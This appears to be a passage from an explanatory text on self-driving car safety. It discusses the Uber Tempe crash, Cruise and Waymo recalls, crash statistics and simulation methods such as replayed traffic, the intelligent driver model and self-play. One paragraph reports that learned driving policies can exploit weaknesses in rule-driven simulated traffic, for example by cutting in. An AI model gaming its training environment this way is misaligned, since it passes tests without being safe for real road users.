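Planning rules then made things worse by limiting and delaying braking. The software was not allowed to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than that, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

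Based on the recorded speeds, a correct forecast 2.6 seconds before impact could have prevented the crash, even with the same braking rules. The car was then almost 50 m from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 m within its braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it still needed about 40 m but had only 22 m, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Two backups also failed. The operator was watching a television show on her phone, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated that braking system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

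After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even if a collision is unavoidable. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

Classifiers like the one in Uber's car are normally trained on labelled examples, so the unstable classification was probably a failure of a learned component. But Uber designed the system to discard the object's history, assign goals by class and suppress braking, and a better classifier would not have corrected those decisions.

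### A bus, a gate and a line of cones

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has front and rear sections joined by a flexible coupling. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that it would pull the rear section along, so the car braked too late.

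The prediction failed because it relied on an outdated estimate of the front, even though the rear section was slowing in plain view. The robot arm's frozen shield similarly relied on a hazard's old position. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks before the crash. It updated its cars two days after the crash and recalled the software on 300 of them.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had trouble with much simpler hazards. Its vehicles collided with gates, chains across the road and similar barriers. Waymo's recall report on these collisions, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 1,212 vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had asked about seven such collisions that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo then told it about nine more. None caused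 an injury.

A car does not need to predict the motion of a chain across a driveway, so the fault must lie in perception or planning. The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, without separating the two. A car can therefore hit a stationary hazard because the hazard is hard to see or because the software does not treat it as something that blocks the road.

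Two recalls in 2026 also involve fixed hazards. One, according to NHTSA, covered Waymo cars that could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Since the cars slowed, they had probably detected something, so driving on would be a planning failure.

The other concerns roadworks. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed motorway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible reasons. The software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, a perception failure, or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, a planning failure. The second resembles the failure of the reactive drone shield, which swerved away from moving obstacles into walls, though the filing does not specify whether the other hazards were moving.

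### Children and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may cross the road in front of it. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had detected the bus and stopped, so the failure seems to be in the planning rules for when to move again.

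A software update did not resolve the problem. The NTSB is investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November. Most of the incidents in question happened after Waymo said the update was fully installed, according to the inquiry's entry in The Machine Record, an online registry. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

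These cars broke a rule that protects people whom drivers and sensors may be unable to see. A similar danger arose on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby. The car could not predict the child's path until the child was visible, but it could control its speed beforehand, like the robot that slows down before a blind corner.

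### Crash rates by type of hazard

Individual crashes show how the software fails, but not how often. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver. The middle column of the table gives the estimated number of crashes with a reported injury that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

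| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

An earlier analysis in the same series, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*), covered 56.7 million miles. It also found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

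Front-to-rear crashes fell least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because the robotaxi is usually the vehicle in front. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined 64 Waymo crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. In two-vehicle crashes, the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead twice and was hit from behind 13 times. The Waymo car was stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes.

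In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found the same pattern across all US operators in 2021–2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Automated cars are often hit even though they meet the standard of passive safety.

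Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles, but their data are too sparse to rank individual hazards. They counted only one crash with a fixed object and one with a pedestrian, so the true rate could be between 2% and 109% of the human rate for fixed objects, and between 3% and 169% for pedestrians. For cyclists, the estimate was 119% of the human rate, based on three crashes, with a range from 38% to more than 300%. Waymo's larger data set shows a clear reduction for cyclists, though it counts only crashes with injuries.

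The low number of single-vehicle crashes does not mean that robotaxis handle fixed hazards reliably. The human figures include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, who can hit a wall they would otherwise have easily avoided. A robotaxi avoids those crashes without being especially good at recognizing obstacles. The 16 collisions with gates and chains would not appear in the injury table because nobody was hurt.

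Empty cars also lower the injury figures. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined had nobody on board, and Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in crash severity to this. Empty cars can't explain the reduction in pedestrian injuries, since a pedestrian is just as exposed to an empty car as to an occupied one.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

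Developers can't let a driving policy learn by hitting real pedestrians, so they do much of the training and testing in simulation. A common method replays a recording of real traffic with the policy in place of one of the recorded cars. The other road users behave realistically because they move exactly as they did in the recording, but they cannot respond to anything the policy does.

This can cause collisions that would not happen on a road. Suppose the recorded car was driving at 10 m/s with another car 15 m behind it at the same speed. The policy brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 16.7 m, which takes 3.3 seconds. In that time the replayed car behind covers 33.3 m and drives into it. A policy trained this way may learn not to brake earlier than the human did.

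The opposite error is also possible. A recorded driver who stopped to let the original car turn will stop at the same moment in every replay, even if the policy drives aggressively, so the policy may learn that forcing its way into traffic is safe.

The usual alternative is to control the other cars by a rule. In the *intelligent driver model*, a car's acceleration depends on its speed *v* and on the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead:

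$$\dot v=a\Big[1-\Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^4-\Big(\frac{s^*}{s}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, *a* the maximum acceleration, *b* a comfortable braking rate, $s_0$ the minimum gap, *T* the preferred time gap and Δ*v* the closing speed. One second into the example above, the policy's car has slowed to 7 m/s and the gap is 13.5 m. With $v_0$ = 15 m/s, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s², $s_0$ = 2 m and *T* = 1.5 s, a following car still at 10 m/s would brake at about 3.4 m/s².

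*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested the same planners in the same scenes with both kinds of traffic. The tests used nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort.

| What controls the test car | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
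|---|---|---|
| The human driver's recorded path | 94 | 80 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best | 93 | 92 |
| The intelligent driver model | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small network trained to imitate human paths | 50 | 54 |

In reactive traffic, the planners' scores changed by at most four points and their order stayed the same, but the recorded human path lost 14 points. The driver was responding to real traffic. The simulated cars soon stop matching that traffic, and the recorded path cannot adjust to them. Human driving that was good on the road therefore scores worse than PDM-Closed's rules, more because of the simulation than because of the human's driving.

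The planners' results change little between nuPlan's two modes, but this does not prove that reactions are unimportant. In the reactive mode, only vehicles react, and mainly to whatever is in front of them. Pedestrians follow the recording in both modes, so neither mode tests how a planner copes with someone who hesitates at the kerb because of the car.

The comparison also concerns testing rather than training. A policy that trains with rule-driven cars can learn to exploit the rule's weaknesses. For example, if the cars behind it always brake in time, the policy isn't penalized for cutting in. Gulino, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *Waymax* that policies trained by reinforcement learning could overfit to the simulated drivers.

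### Learning among copies

In self-play, the other road users are learners too. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy this way, without any recordings of human driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 agents in one scene, all running the same policy. It simulates 42 years of driving per hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors. Training covered 1.6 billion km.

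Each agent earns reward for reaching its destinations and loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and similar faults. Agents that all drove the same way would give each other poor practice, so the software gives each agent its own reward weights and includes them in the policy's input. One agent's weights may strongly favor comfort, while another's mostly favor arriving quickly. The policy therefore learns many driving styles and how to share the road with agents that use them.

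In long simulated drives, the finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It also beat the best earlier results on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. The traffic in these benchmarks came from other sources, so these results are stronger evidence than a low collision rate among the policy's own copies.

The few remaining collisions show how much a simulator's traffic can affect the result. On nuPlan, the policy collided in 15 of 1,118 scenes. The researchers attribute nine of these to bad starting positions or sensor noise, such as an object that appeared inside the car's outline. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action, and in the other two, another road user ran a red light. On Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. In 104, a rule-driven car unavoidably hit the policy's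 car, and another 78 began with a collision already under way. The researchers considered the remaining five avoidable and the policy's fault. The result depends heavily on their judgement of fault, since the total count is about 37 times as high.

### Do the copies behave like people?

The agents learned much of ordinary driving on their own, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy looks realistic compared with human driving. But many traffic habits are conventions, such as who goes first when two cars reach a narrow gap together. Self-play rewards any convention that all copies of the policy share, whether or not people use it. A policy could therefore be safe among its copies but misjudge a human, as the robots misjudged unfamiliar partners at a junction.

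One way to make self-play agents more compatible with human drivers is to add a small amount of human data. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people, which needed only 30 minutes of human driving data. The agents reached their goals 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time. Compared with agents from plain self-play, they drove more like the people in the recordings and did better on indirect measures of coordination with human drivers, especially in scenes with a lot of interaction. The measures are indirect because the recorded drivers could not react to the agents.

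Varying the reward weights produces impatient drivers and cautious ones, but every copy still pays attention and has a reason to avoid a crash. The woman in Tempe crossed in front of an approaching car at night, and the NTSB thought that drug use might have impaired her judgement. Copies that lose reward whenever they are hit would rarely cross like that, so training includes such people only if the designer adds them, for example as agents that ignore the car.

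Self-play also does little to address perception. Gigaflow gives the policy the positions and speeds of nearby agents without using cameras or laser scans. In Tempe, such a policy would have received the woman's sideways speed at every step, whereas the real car's software discarded that information each time it reclassified her.
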